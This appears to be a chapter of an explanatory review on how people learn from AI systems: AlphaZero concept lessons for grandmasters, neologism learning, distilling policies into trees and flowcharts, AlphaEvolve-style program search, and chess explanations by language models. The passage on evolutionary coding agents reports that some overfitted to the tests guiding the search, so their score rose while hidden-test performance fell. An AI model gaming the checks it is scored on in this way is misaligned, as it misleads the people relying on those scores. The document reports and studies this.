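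Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to pursue long-term and preventive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They acknowledge that this description may not be complete and that what the two puzzles share may be unclear. Their graph of how the vector relates to concepts that people have named links it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give some idea of what the concept involves, but a player couldn't choose a move from them.

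### Four grandmasters

The trial had three phases. The players first solved a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, different from the other players', with four puzzles per concept in each phase. The researchers didn't explain the concepts in words or tell the players which puzzles shared a concept.

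The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. Kramnik co-wrote the earlier study of human concepts in AlphaZero, so at least one of the players already knew its play well. The published scores are anonymous.

| Player | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Gain in puzzles |
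|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The 2023 version reports the percentages, and the 2025 version also gives the number of puzzles. (The later version lists the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points printed beside it fits 7 of 16.)

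The gains are less certain than the percentages suggest. The fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and someone with a constant 40% chance of solving each puzzle would solve between 4 and 8 out of 16 about 80% of the time. The first player's result is harder to explain by chance. If those five correct answers had been spread randomly across the puzzles before and after the lesson, all five would have come after it only about 2% of the time.

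Altogether the players solved 13 puzzles before the lessons and 24 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. (The standard error measures how much the average is likely to vary by chance.)

The published standard error seems too small. The usual formula gives at least 0.32 for eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figure. The players probably improved, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

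It is also unclear why the players improved. The trial had no control group of players who only practised, which Michie's test requires. The final puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, which balances difficulty on average, but with only four puzzles per concept, a single easy one affects the scores noticeably.

The players may also have learned to expect moves that aren't obvious. Anyone who has just seen a dozen solutions in which AlphaZero doesn't play the obvious move will be suspicious of obvious moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, and argue that elite players are less susceptible because they routinely look for surprising ideas. That is reasonable, but one of these players had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first 12 puzzles, and so could still have changed approach considerably.

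Because each player studied different concepts, the researchers could have improved the design simply by giving every player some of the others' puzzles before and after the lesson. If players had improved as much on concepts they hadn't studied as on their own, the lesson would have taught them a general attitude. A larger improvement on their own concepts would have been good evidence that they had learned them.

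The trial also counted AlphaZero's move as the correct answer. According to the 2023 version, a player who chose it for the wrong reason got no credit. This guards against lucky guesses but makes the score depend on someone's judgement of the reasoning. In some puzzles, AlphaZero's choice was clearly important. In one, most players would keep attacking Black's king with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back and starts to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. In others, a player may have received no credit for a different move that was nearly as strong.

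AlphaZero's move may also be best only for AlphaZero. A person who gives up a queen for a long-term advantage has to play well for many more moves to benefit from it, and might do better with an ordinary move. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, while people can take advantage of an opponent's limited skill, time or energy. The researchers could have tested whether the concepts help people by giving only some players the lesson, then having all of them finish the games against strong opponents.

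AlphaZero plays chess so well that agreement with it is a reasonable measure of a player's progress. But suppose a hospital taught Daphne its program's concepts and measured her progress by how often she then agreed with the program. Her score would rise just as much if the concepts were wrong.

Schut and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. Still, the results suggest that a few examples, without a verbal explanation, can be enough for experts to start finding moves they had missed.

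### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples partly because nobody had words for the concepts. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim (Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study) argued in a 2025 position paper that existing human languages are inadequate for understanding AI. They expect machines' concepts to become too complex for our present vocabulary, and propose new words for discussing those concepts with language models. Hewitt summarizes the proposal and later experiments in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*.

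The experiments use a technique called neologism learning. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a new word, written "~concept", with its own embedding, and freeze the rest of the model. They then train the new embedding on requests that end with "Give me a ~concept answer", paired with replies that share some property. Whatever the model learns from these examples is stored in the new embedding. The researchers can ask the model in ordinary English what the new word means.

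In an early experiment, all the replies were terse single sentences. When the researchers asked the model, Google's small Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms of the new word, it suggested "lack", among others. They had wanted something like "short" or "concise", so they took this for a failure. But when they asked for a tiramisu recipe and requested "a lack answer", the model listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and told the cook to repeat. Explicitly requesting a single sentence did not produce replies that were terse in this way. Asking for "a lack answer" also shortened the recipe from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, though less drastically.

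Hewitt calls "lack" a machine-only synonym, a description that seems odd to people but works for models. He and his co-workers test such descriptions with plug-in evaluation: they replace the new word in a prompt with the description and check whether the replies have the same property. They also ask the model for longer descriptions. After Gemma was trained on incorrect answers, its output described "~concept" answers as showing no understanding of the prompt.

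Plug-in evaluation is useful because a description can't pass just by sounding plausible. But it tests whether the description works on a model, and "lack" passed even though it explained nothing to people. To find out whether people understand a new word, researchers would have to test whether people can apply it correctly to new cases.

People already understand the properties in these examples, brevity and incorrectness. That makes them good for testing the technique, but they can't show whether a new word could teach people a concept they lacked. Hewitt adds that researchers don't yet know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned in this way.

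The two projects could be combined, with neologism learning giving a name to the unnamed concept that Schut and colleagues' method produces examples of. But AlphaZero can't discuss chess in English, so researchers would need a language model that could learn the concept from AlphaZero's prototypes. A player might then learn the concept by asking the language model questions as well as by studying positions.

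### How to tell whether a concept is new

A new vector can represent an idea that people already have. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice combines ideas that strong players know well, such as provoking a pawn move and giving up material for a long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues accept this, but argue that a concept can still be new if it adapts known ideas to particular arrangements of pieces that require their own considerations. They also observe that describing any concept in words will make it sound familiar, because the words already have familiar meanings.

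The researchers suggest that people miss these moves because they have firm expectations about which concepts apply in which positions, while AlphaZero has formed its own and is more flexible. It places less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. This explanation is also consistent with the moves using familiar ideas in unusual positions. If so, a grandmaster may know every part of a plan but never think of using it in that position. That would still be worth teaching, but it is a smaller gap than not knowing the idea at all.

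The novelty score can't show whether people lack a concept, because it compares AlphaZero's games with human games, which contain only the moves people chose to play. A player may know an idea but rarely get a chance to use it, or may often consider it and reject it. In either case, the games would contain little evidence that the player knew the idea.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a further doubt by suggesting that people often know a concept and recognize it in a position, but don't play the move because they miss something later in the line. The grandmaster who moved the bishop straight to e3 may have considered g5 and not seen that White could safely lose the queen four moves later. In that case, AlphaZero calculated better, but the grandmaster didn't lack a concept.

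Researchers could test this by showing some grandmasters the key moves that follow AlphaZero's move before they choose their own. If they choose AlphaZero's move but do no better than before on other puzzles for the same concept, they had probably failed to calculate the moves that follow it. If they still reject it because the resulting position looks bad, they probably understand such positions differently from AlphaZero.

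Another experiment could compare teaching the concept with teaching its parts. One group would study ordinary lessons on provoking pawn moves and on long-term sacrifices, and another would spend the same time studying AlphaZero's prototypes. If both groups then did equally well on new prototypes, the supposed concept would add little to what chess teachers already know.

Researchers could check whether a concept is new by searching old games and commentaries for positions that meet the vector's conditions. They could also show prototypes to experts without revealing where the prototypes came from. If the experts independently gave them the same familiar name, the concept would already be known. If the experts had no name for it but agreed on which new positions belonged with the prototypes, that would be good evidence of a real concept that chess players had not yet identified.

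The test should include positions where the concept seems to apply but doesn't. In the bishop puzzle, the researchers could test players on the queen sacrifice once with Black's pawn on h6 and once with it on h7. A player who had only learned that AlphaZero tends to make surprising sacrifices might give up the queen both times, but one who understood this sacrifice would do it only with the pawn on h6.

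## Rewriting a strategy as rules, flowcharts or programs

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common. Researchers can instead rewrite a strategy in a readable form, such as a flowchart or a short program, that makes nearly the same decisions as the original. They only need to see what the network does in many situations, not how it works inside.

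### Copying a network into a tree

The obvious way to copy a network into a decision tree is to record the network's decisions and train the tree to reproduce them. But one mistake may put the tree in a situation the network would never have reached, so the records don't cover it.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces a method called VIPER that avoids this problem. The network plays a few games, and VIPER trains a first tree on its decisions. The tree then plays, and VIPER records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reached. It trains a new tree on all the records so far and repeats the process. After many rounds (80 for the video game Pong), it keeps the tree that performs best.

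VIPER also concentrates on situations where a mistake would be expensive. Before training each tree, it draws a sample of the records, and the chance of drawing situation *s* is proportional to

*V*(*s*) − min<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*s*,*a*).

*Q*(*s*,*a*) is the expected total reward if the network takes action *a* now and then plays as usual, and *V*(*s*) is the same quantity for the action with the highest expected reward. The weight is how much expected reward the network would lose by taking the worst available action instead of the best. Suppose that in Pong the ball is far away, and the network can expect to score 10 more points with the best move and 9.9 with the worst. The weight is 0.1. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the worst move would lower the expected score by a whole point, the weight is 1, so VIPER is ten times as likely to draw that record.

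The network Bastani and colleagues copied won every point at Pong, for the maximum score of 21. VIPER matched this with a tree of 769 nodes, where a node is either a question or an action at the end of a branch. Without the weighting, the tree needed 7,967 nodes. A single question was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. The tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly lower than the network (4,014 against 4,189). According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance between size and performance.

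The weighting relies on the network's own estimate of how much the choice of move matters, and KataGo's estimates were badly wrong when its rings of stones were in danger. If KataGo rated every move as winning, VIPER would give those positions little weight, and the resulting tree would not show that rings are dangerous.

### A flowchart for deciding what to look up

*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) describes AI-Interpret, which produces rules for people to follow. The researchers tested it on a game in which a monkey climbs a tree by one of six paths, each three steps long. Twelve spots in the tree hide gains or losses. Before moving, the player can give up one point to look at any spot.

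The strategy decides which spots to look at and when to stop looking, so it is a simple case of metacognition. A computer can find the best strategy, but that strategy has to cover more than 16 million possible states of the player's knowledge. AI-Interpret simplifies it as follows:

1. Run the best strategy repeatedly and record its decisions.
2. For each decision, check which statements from a prepared vocabulary are true, such as "this spot is on the highest level among those not yet seen". The researchers' vocabulary had 14,206 statements.
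3. Group the decisions that have similar true statements, and discard any group with less than 2.5% of the decisions.
4. Search for a short rule, made of these statements joined by "and" and "or", that reproduces the remaining decisions.
5. Try the rule in simulated games. If it earns at least 70% of the original's average reward, accept it. Otherwise drop the group that contributes least to a good description, and return to step 4.

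The researchers then translated each rule by hand into a flowchart. When the biggest gains and losses are at the last step, the player should look at spots on the last level until one shows the maximum gain of 48, then stop looking. When the biggest gains and losses are at the first step, the player should look at all the first-level spots and then move. The flowchart is more complicated when all the steps have the same range of rewards.

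In each of three experiments, one group played ten rounds with the flowchart and another played without it. The analyses included 157, 146 and 119 people. The table gives the average points per round for the two strategies and the median for people.

| Biggest gains and losses | Best strategy | Flowchart followed exactly | People with flowchart | People without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the last step | 39.97 | 39.17 | 36.80 | 33.25 |
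| At the first step | 30.14 | 28.47 | 24.45 | 22.85 |
| Same at every step | 9.33 | 7.03 | 6.20 | 4.00 |

The flowchart clearly improved scores in the first and third games (*p* < 0.001 for both). In the second, the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.14), perhaps because people tend to look at the first step anyway. In the first game, simplifying the strategy lowered the score by less than one point, and people lost over two more by using the flowchart imperfectly. In the third, simplifying the strategy lowered the score by 2.3 points, a quarter of the total, although Skirzyński and colleagues say the flowchart performs almost as well as the best strategy.

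People with the flowchart also made choices that agreed with it more often, by about 20 to 28 percentage points. Part of this difference may be because their bonus depended on following the flowchart, while the other group's depended on points. This makes the flowchart group's higher scores more convincing, since they weren't paid for points.

A fourth experiment, with 440 people, compared flowcharts with feedback after each round. The median score was 20.10 with a flowchart and 14.25 with feedback. But the feedback covered only whether the player's first move was right, and gave no advice about which spots to look at, so better feedback might have made the difference much smaller. The flowcharts also remained available throughout, so none of these experiments tested whether people would remember the strategy without them.

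### Writing the strategy as code from the start

Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) search for programs without needing a trained strategy to copy. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve uses a loop similar to natural selection. A language model writes variations on existing programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores them, and the better ones become starting points for the next round. AlphaEvolve can change a whole codebase, whereas FunSearch could change only a single function.

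One of AlphaEvolve's programs helps assign computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory first, its unused processor capacity is stranded, because no further job can run there. The technical paper *AlphaEvolve* prints the rule that ranks the machines. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

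−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and the scheduler favours the highest score. A machine on which the job would take half of each resource scores −3. One on which it would take 20% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory scores −5.25, because *m*/*c* is 4. One on which it would take 10% of each scores −2.2 and ranks first.

Basic algebra shows that the two ratios add up to at least 2, and that they reach this minimum when *c* and *m* are equal. The rule therefore favours machines whose resources the job would use up evenly, which makes sense as a way to avoid leaving one resource unusable because the other has run out. The rule also favours machines with plenty of room. This is harder to explain, since a common approach to packing problems is to fill the fullest container that still has space. AlphaEvolve developed the rule for Google's mix of jobs, and the tendency to choose machines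 with more room may depend on that mix.

Google's engineers tested the rule in a simulator, on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen, before they introduced it everywhere. According to Google DeepMind's own announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had by then been in use for over a year and recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

The team says it chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. If a job goes to an unexpected machine, an engineer can calculate the scores by hand to see why. Mistakes are also relatively harmless, because the rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found capable of running the job.

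Someone still has to supply the right score for this method, because readable code can be optimized for the wrong goal as effectively as a network can. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

More systems like this have appeared since. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is an open-source version that can run on freely available language models. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) uses language-model agents that persist throughout the search and that design and run their own experiments.

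### What 95% agreement hides

Suppose a tree agrees with the original strategy on 95% of single decisions, and a game takes 20 decisions. If the disagreements are independent, the chance that the tree matches the original all the way through is

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36,

or about 36%. To match it through nine games out of ten, the tree would have to agree on about 99.5% of single decisions.

Real disagreements may not be independent, which can greatly change how many games match completely. With agreement on 95% of single decisions, the tree would match the original throughout 95% of games if all the disagreements happened in one game out of every 20, but in no games if exactly one happened in every game.

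A strategy with more disagreements can even get better results than one with fewer. Bastani and colleagues prove this with an example in which an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The agent earns the most points by going left and turning off just before the end. If it always goes left, it departs from this best strategy only at the turning, but earns nothing. Always going right differs from the best strategy almost everywhere, yet it leads to another reward and scores within one point of the best strategy.

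A decision tree with a limited number of questions may also disagree with the strategy it copies mostly in rare cases, because it gains most of its agreement from common cases. Suppose that ten of 1,000 patients with chest pain have a tear in the aorta, and that a blood thinner could kill those ten. The hospital's program gives the drug only to the other 990. The rule "give the blood thinner" agrees with the program 99% of the time, but it gives the drug to all ten patients it could kill.

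VIPER would give those ten cases a large weight if the network had estimated the danger correctly. AI-Interpret might discard them. They make up only 1% of the decisions, and even if all ten patients died, average survival would fall by one percentage point, so the rule would easily pass a test that requires 70% of the original reward.

Yet AI-Interpret often couldn't find rules without leaving cases out. In ten attempts at each of 12 test problems, it always succeeded. The older method it builds on, which doesn't drop any cases, succeeded in 27% of attempts, and a version that dropped cases at random succeeded in 37.5%. If a hospital used such a flowchart, it would be sensible to give doctors a list of the cases the method left out.

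How much a disagreement between the tree and the network matters also depends on whether the tree replaces the network. If the hospital uses the tree to make decisions, Daphne can read the rule being applied, and the tree's results matter more than how closely it matches the network. If the network still makes the decisions and the tree only explains them, Daphne reads a false explanation whenever the two disagree.

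### Readable but not understood

VIPER's 769-node Pong tree contains 384 questions. A person can follow any one decision by answering at most 16 of them, but few people could read all 384 and describe how the tree plays.

Tests can miss mistakes in small trees too. Bastani and colleagues made a 31-node tree that copied a network playing a simplified version of Pong with one paddle and a wall. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games. They then used a program that checks logical formulas to search for a starting position from which the tree could lose, and it found one. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network didn't make this mistake, so the copying introduced it.

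Once the researchers had the example, they found the part of the tree responsible and added a question to correct it. The checking program then proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses in their model of the game. The simple form was valuable because it made the tree easy to check and repair. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify, which doesn't require a person to understand the whole tree.

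A reader also needs to know what the quantities in the questions mean. The Pong tree uses quantities such as the ball's position and speed. If researchers built a tree from a network's unlabelled activations, people could follow its branches but would not know what they meant. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this by writing the vocabulary themselves and asking participants in pilot experiments which wording they preferred. Even a named quantity can confuse people. In the code for AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, *c* and *m* are called residuals, which suggests amounts left over, but they are the shares that the job would use.

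People sometimes understand every line of a program but not why it works. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) quotes the FunSearch team's claim that its programs "tend to be interpretable", and examines rules for fitting items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. *Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) describes a familiar rule, which is to put each item in the bin with the least free space that can still hold it. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) prints evolved rules that score a bin by how much space would be left after adding the item, with cut-offs such as 3, 5 and 7. Anyone can apply these rules by hand, but nothing in the code shows why a cut-off is 7 rather than 8.

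Such unexplained numbers seem to accumulate during program search. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common change was adjusting numerical constants, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to improve its score. On mathematical problems, the best program typically had 1.7 times as many numbers as the starting program, but only 1.33 times as many lines. About 30% of the lines added during the searches were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

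Some improvements also worked only on the tests used during the search. Pelleriti and colleagues scored programs for competition problems on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. In one case, the score that guided the search rose while the program's rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. It took new tests to reveal the overfitting, even though anyone could read the code.

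To find out why a program works, researchers can remove parts of it or change its constants and run it again. Pelleriti and colleagues provide tools for this. These experiments are much like interventions on a neural network, although choosing what to change is easier when the parts are lines of code.

People may also struggle with a good solution because it is unfamiliar. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) proposes measuring how interpretable a packing solution is partly by how closely it follows a simple, familiar procedure, since people find large departures harder to understand. If so, the solutions that differ most from what people already do will tend to be the hardest to understand, even when every step is visible.

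### Should the model be simple from the start?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of relying on explanations of opaque ones. An explanation that doesn't match the opaque model perfectly is wrong about some cases, and a doctor may not know whether her patient is one of them. If the explanation did match perfectly, it could replace the model. Rudin also argued that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age and blood pressure, simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones.

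The objection about unfaithful explanations is hard to answer, but the recommendation also depends on the claim about performance, and the evidence for that is mixed. One question was enough to balance the pole, and AlphaEvolve's short scheduling rule did better than deep reinforcement learning. But the flowchart for the third monkey game scored a quarter fewer points, and the running robot's tree was enormous and still performed slightly worse than the network. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing chess like AlphaZero. Part of a strategy's success may come from thousands of small exceptions that a simple form leaves out.

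A complicated model can also help people find a simple one. Bastani and colleagues trained a tree for the pole problem by an older method, without a finished network to copy, and it scored only 104 points out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. VIPER's one-question tree, which was copied from a network, scored all 200. This doesn't contradict Rudin's argument, which is about the model that makes the final decisions.

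Daphne's hospital could therefore train both kinds of model and compare them on patients left out of the training data, especially those with rare and dangerous conditions. If the simple model did as well, there would be little reason to use the other. If two more patients in every thousand would die with the simple model, the hospital would have to consider whether doctors who could read its rules would catch enough of its mistakes to make up the difference. It could test this by comparing how well doctors do with each model.

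Willa already has an interpretable rule, "prioritize family relationships". No agreed score measures what she loses by following such a simple rule, and reading it more closely won't show her when to make an exception.

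## Explanations that a model gives in words

A flowchart or a program gives people a rule to follow but usually no reason for it. A language model can give both in ordinary sentences. But it writes just as fluently when it is wrong, so readers need a way to test what it writes, and the right test depends on what the sentences are about.

Suppose a language model advises Daphne against an operation. If she asks why, its answer is an account of its own decision. If a separate hospital program made the decision and the language model only puts it into words, the answer is an account of that program's decision. If Daphne then spends an hour asking the language model which patients do badly after this operation, the model is teaching her.

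| What the model produces | Faithful if | Useful if |
|---|---|---|
| An account of its own decision | The considerations it gives are the ones that produced the decision | Readers can spot bad reasons and predict what the model would do in similar cases |
| An account of another system's decision | It matches what that system would do, including when events take an unexpected turn | People who read it decide better |
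| A conversation that teaches | What it teaches matches how the system decides | The learner does better on new cases once the conversation is over |

Chess is a good place to test a model's explanations, because a strong program can score the moves people choose after reading them. Three studies from 2026 do this in different ways.

### Following a plan

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had language models describe the plans of the chess program Stockfish, and then measured how well players did with the descriptions in front of them. They call the task strategy verbalization. It works as follows:

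1. Take a chess puzzle and ask Stockfish for the best move.
2. List the opponent's three strongest replies and Stockfish's best answer to each, and continue in this way to the end of the puzzle.
3. Give the position and this tree of moves to a language model, and ask for a short description that another player could follow.

A description may work only as long as the opponent plays the expected moves. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with noughts and crosses. A player who wins or blocks when possible, and otherwise prefers the centre, then a corner, then a side, draws against an opponent who starts in the centre but can lose to one who starts in a corner. So after each of the player's moves, the researchers tried three strong replies, had the player answer all of them, and continued with the one the player handled worst. Stockfish then evaluated the final position in centipawns, or hundredths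 of a pawn. The researchers converted this number *c* into a probability of winning:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−0.00368*c*</sup>).

An advantage of one pawn gives a score of 0.59.

The first players were language models. OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.622 on 100 puzzles without help, 0.813 with a description that o3 had written from the tree, and 0.851 with the tree itself. Stockfish's own moves scored 0.877. A list of the chess ideas in the puzzle, such as "fork", didn't help o3 (0.611). Language models that wrote a description from such a list alone had to guess the moves, and in one puzzle they recommended illegal captures.

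Asking a model to criticize and revise its own description had mixed results. Revision raised o3's score from 0.813 to 0.851. It lowered o3's score from 0.795 to 0.678 when the descriptions came from a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b. In one example from that model, the revised text was much longer and full of incorrect analysis.

The researchers then recruited 30 university students and gave them 30 puzzles from a children's chess book. Each student solved ten without help, ten with the book's solution and ten with a description by o3. The best possible score on these puzzles was 0.722.

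| Player and test | No description | Book's solution | o3's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, three replies tried | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| Students, expected reply only | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| o3, three replies tried | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |
| o3, expected reply only | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 |

Both kinds of description helped the students, but it is less clear which is better for people. Students did better with the book's solutions when the opponent could vary, but only by 0.018, and their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.12. o3 did better with the machine-written descriptions in both tests. Cui and colleagues conclude that language models may be poor substitutes for human readers, which fits the earlier finding that language-model judges couldn't predict which explanations of circuit faults would help people learn.

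A description can also help someone choose the right move while misdescribing the position. One of o3's descriptions gave "grabbing the d-pawn" with the queen as the first move. The move was correct, but the captured piece was a knight. The tree contains the moves Stockfish would play but no reasons for them, so any reasons in the description come from the language model.

The study measured whether students could follow a plan with its description on the screen throughout the puzzle. It did not test whether they had learned the idea and could apply it to a new position without the description.

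### Do the reasons hold elsewhere?

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, test the reasons for a plan rather than the plan itself. If a move is good because it exposes the enemy king, the king should usually be exposed in the positions that follow it, but not in those that follow a worse move. They call a feature such as an exposed king a motif, and have language models write each motif as a short program that returns True or False for any position.

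Their test uses 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps a modest advantage and another move loses it. For each position, Stockfish plays on in several ways after both moves, producing 12 good positions, where the advantage remains, and 12 bad ones. The researchers also collect eight "nearby negatives", which start with the best move but lose the advantage through a weaker move later. These look much like the good positions.

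The language model sees four good positions and four bad ones. The researchers then test its motif on eight positions of each kind that it hasn't seen, and take the lowest of the three accuracies:

score = min(*A*<sub>good</sub>, *A*<sub>bad</sub>, *A*<sub>nearby</sub>).

In one example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good positions from the bad ones. But the pawn was still on d6 in a nearby negative example, after Black had lost the advantage, so the pawn can't have made the good positions good.

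When the researchers simply asked for motifs, the models mostly produced superficial ones like this. One of Claude Opus 5's motifs required only that each side had a queen and at least one rook. Press and Golubev therefore developed a method called BinProp, which first builds a collection of general motifs:

1. Gather 100,000 positions in which the player to move is clearly better and 100,000 in which that player is clearly worse.
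2. Ask a language model to write a motif *f*.
3. Calculate Δ(*f*), the percentage of winning positions in which *f* is true minus the percentage of losing ones. For "ahead in material", this is 61.5 − 5.5 = 56 points. Discard the motif unless Δ is above one point.
4. Check for overlap. If an existing motif is also true in more than 70% of the winning positions that the new one picks out, keep only the one with the larger Δ.
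5. Give the model the results and ask for another motif, up to 100 times.

To explain a move, BinProp selects up to three motifs from the collection. It gives priority to motifs that have a large Δ and fit the example positions. A language model then turns the selected motifs into prose. The table gives average scores for five of the eight models tested.

| Model | Chess, direct request | Chess, BinProp | Go, direct request | Go, BinProp |
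|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% | 5.1% | 14.9% |

BinProp improved the average for all eight models in both games, although DeepSeek's gain in chess was small enough to be due to chance. In draughts, Fable 5 did worse with BinProp (24.1%) than without it (35.5%).

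A program that returned True or False at random would be right about half the time on each kind of position, and the lowest of its three accuracies would average about 35%, which is higher than any model's average in chess or Go. Motifs can do worse than random guessing because they tend to give the same answer on similar boards. A motif that is true of the good positions is often true of the nearby negatives too, which brings its score close to zero.

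So part of the rise from 3% to 30% might come from motifs whose answers vary more from board to board. Fable 5's motifs could vary in this way, since 19 of the 20 combine several ideas, and the same motif can be true for different reasons in different positions.

Press and Golubev have some evidence that the score also reflects chess knowledge. They built simple position evaluators from sets of ten motifs, and evaluators built from higher-scoring sets tended to agree with Stockfish more often (a correlation of 0.66). They also showed 15 titled players pairs of explanations without revealing which method had produced each. The players preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so an even split remains possible. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time.

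The score applies to the program that detects the motif. The prose is written afterwards, and the only evidence about it is the players' preferences, which don't show that anyone has learned to find better moves. Press and Golubev also don't claim that the motifs are faithful, meaning that they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning.

An adapted version of Cui and colleagues' method scored only 2.4% on the same 100 chess positions, or 2.8% when the model also saw the example positions. A plan sets out how to answer each reply, whereas the test requires a feature that will still be there many moves later, so the low scores don't mean the plans were bad. A list of ideas was nearly useless to Cui's players when they had to choose a move. A player needs the plan to play the current position, and the idea behind it to recognize a similar opportunity later.

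Press and Golubev also used BinProp on AlphaGo's move 37. They found three features that were present after the move and absent after KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives. But they compared only one eight-move continuation of each move, so the features may come from those continuations rather than from move 37 itself.

### A player that explains its own moves

In both of these studies, Stockfish chose the moves and a language model had to account for them. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, trained one system, QUEEN, to do both. It has about four billion weights, far fewer than the leading chatbots. They built it in stages:

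1. Connect the network of Leela Chess Zero to a small general-purpose language model, so that the language model can use Leela's activations while it writes.
2. Train the connections on questions with checkable answers, such as which pieces attack d5 after a given series of moves.
3. Train the system on about 8,400 explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out those that recommended illegal moves or serious mistakes.
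4. Have the system suggest three moves in a new position and explain the position after each one. Another language model combines these explanations into one for the original position.
5. Discard the combined explanation if Stockfish finds its main line worse than the one the system originally gave. Train the system on the rest, and repeat steps 4 and 5.

The system learns to write immediately what it could previously write only after examining three moves. AlphaZero's network learned from its own search in a similar way.

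After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201. The median grandmaster is rated 2730 in fast games on Lichess. Each model played only 32 games, so these ratings are imprecise, but the gap between QUEEN and the chatbots is large.

An explanation from QUEEN includes the moves it expects to follow. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a serious mistake 91.6% of the time, but the whole line did so only 68.8% of the time. In nearly a quarter of the puzzles, then, QUEEN supported an acceptable move with a faulty line. (GPT-5.6 Sol managed 81.9% and 65.1%.)

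Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the prose from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 3.51 for its choice of lines to discuss, the same as Sol's own explanations, but only 2.76 for its use of chess ideas, compared with 3.61 for Sol. The strongest player was therefore worse at naming the ideas behind its moves than several weaker ones. The researchers suggest that invented patterns survive when the second language model combines explanations. Their filter also makes this likely because Stockfish checks only the moves, so a false remark about a pin gets through if the recommended line is good.

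Sol's grades may be biased, because Sol graded its own explanations alongside a competitor's and also wrote QUEEN's first training examples. None of the three evaluations (the games, the predicted lines and the grades) involved human readers, so they can't show whether anyone would learn from QUEEN.

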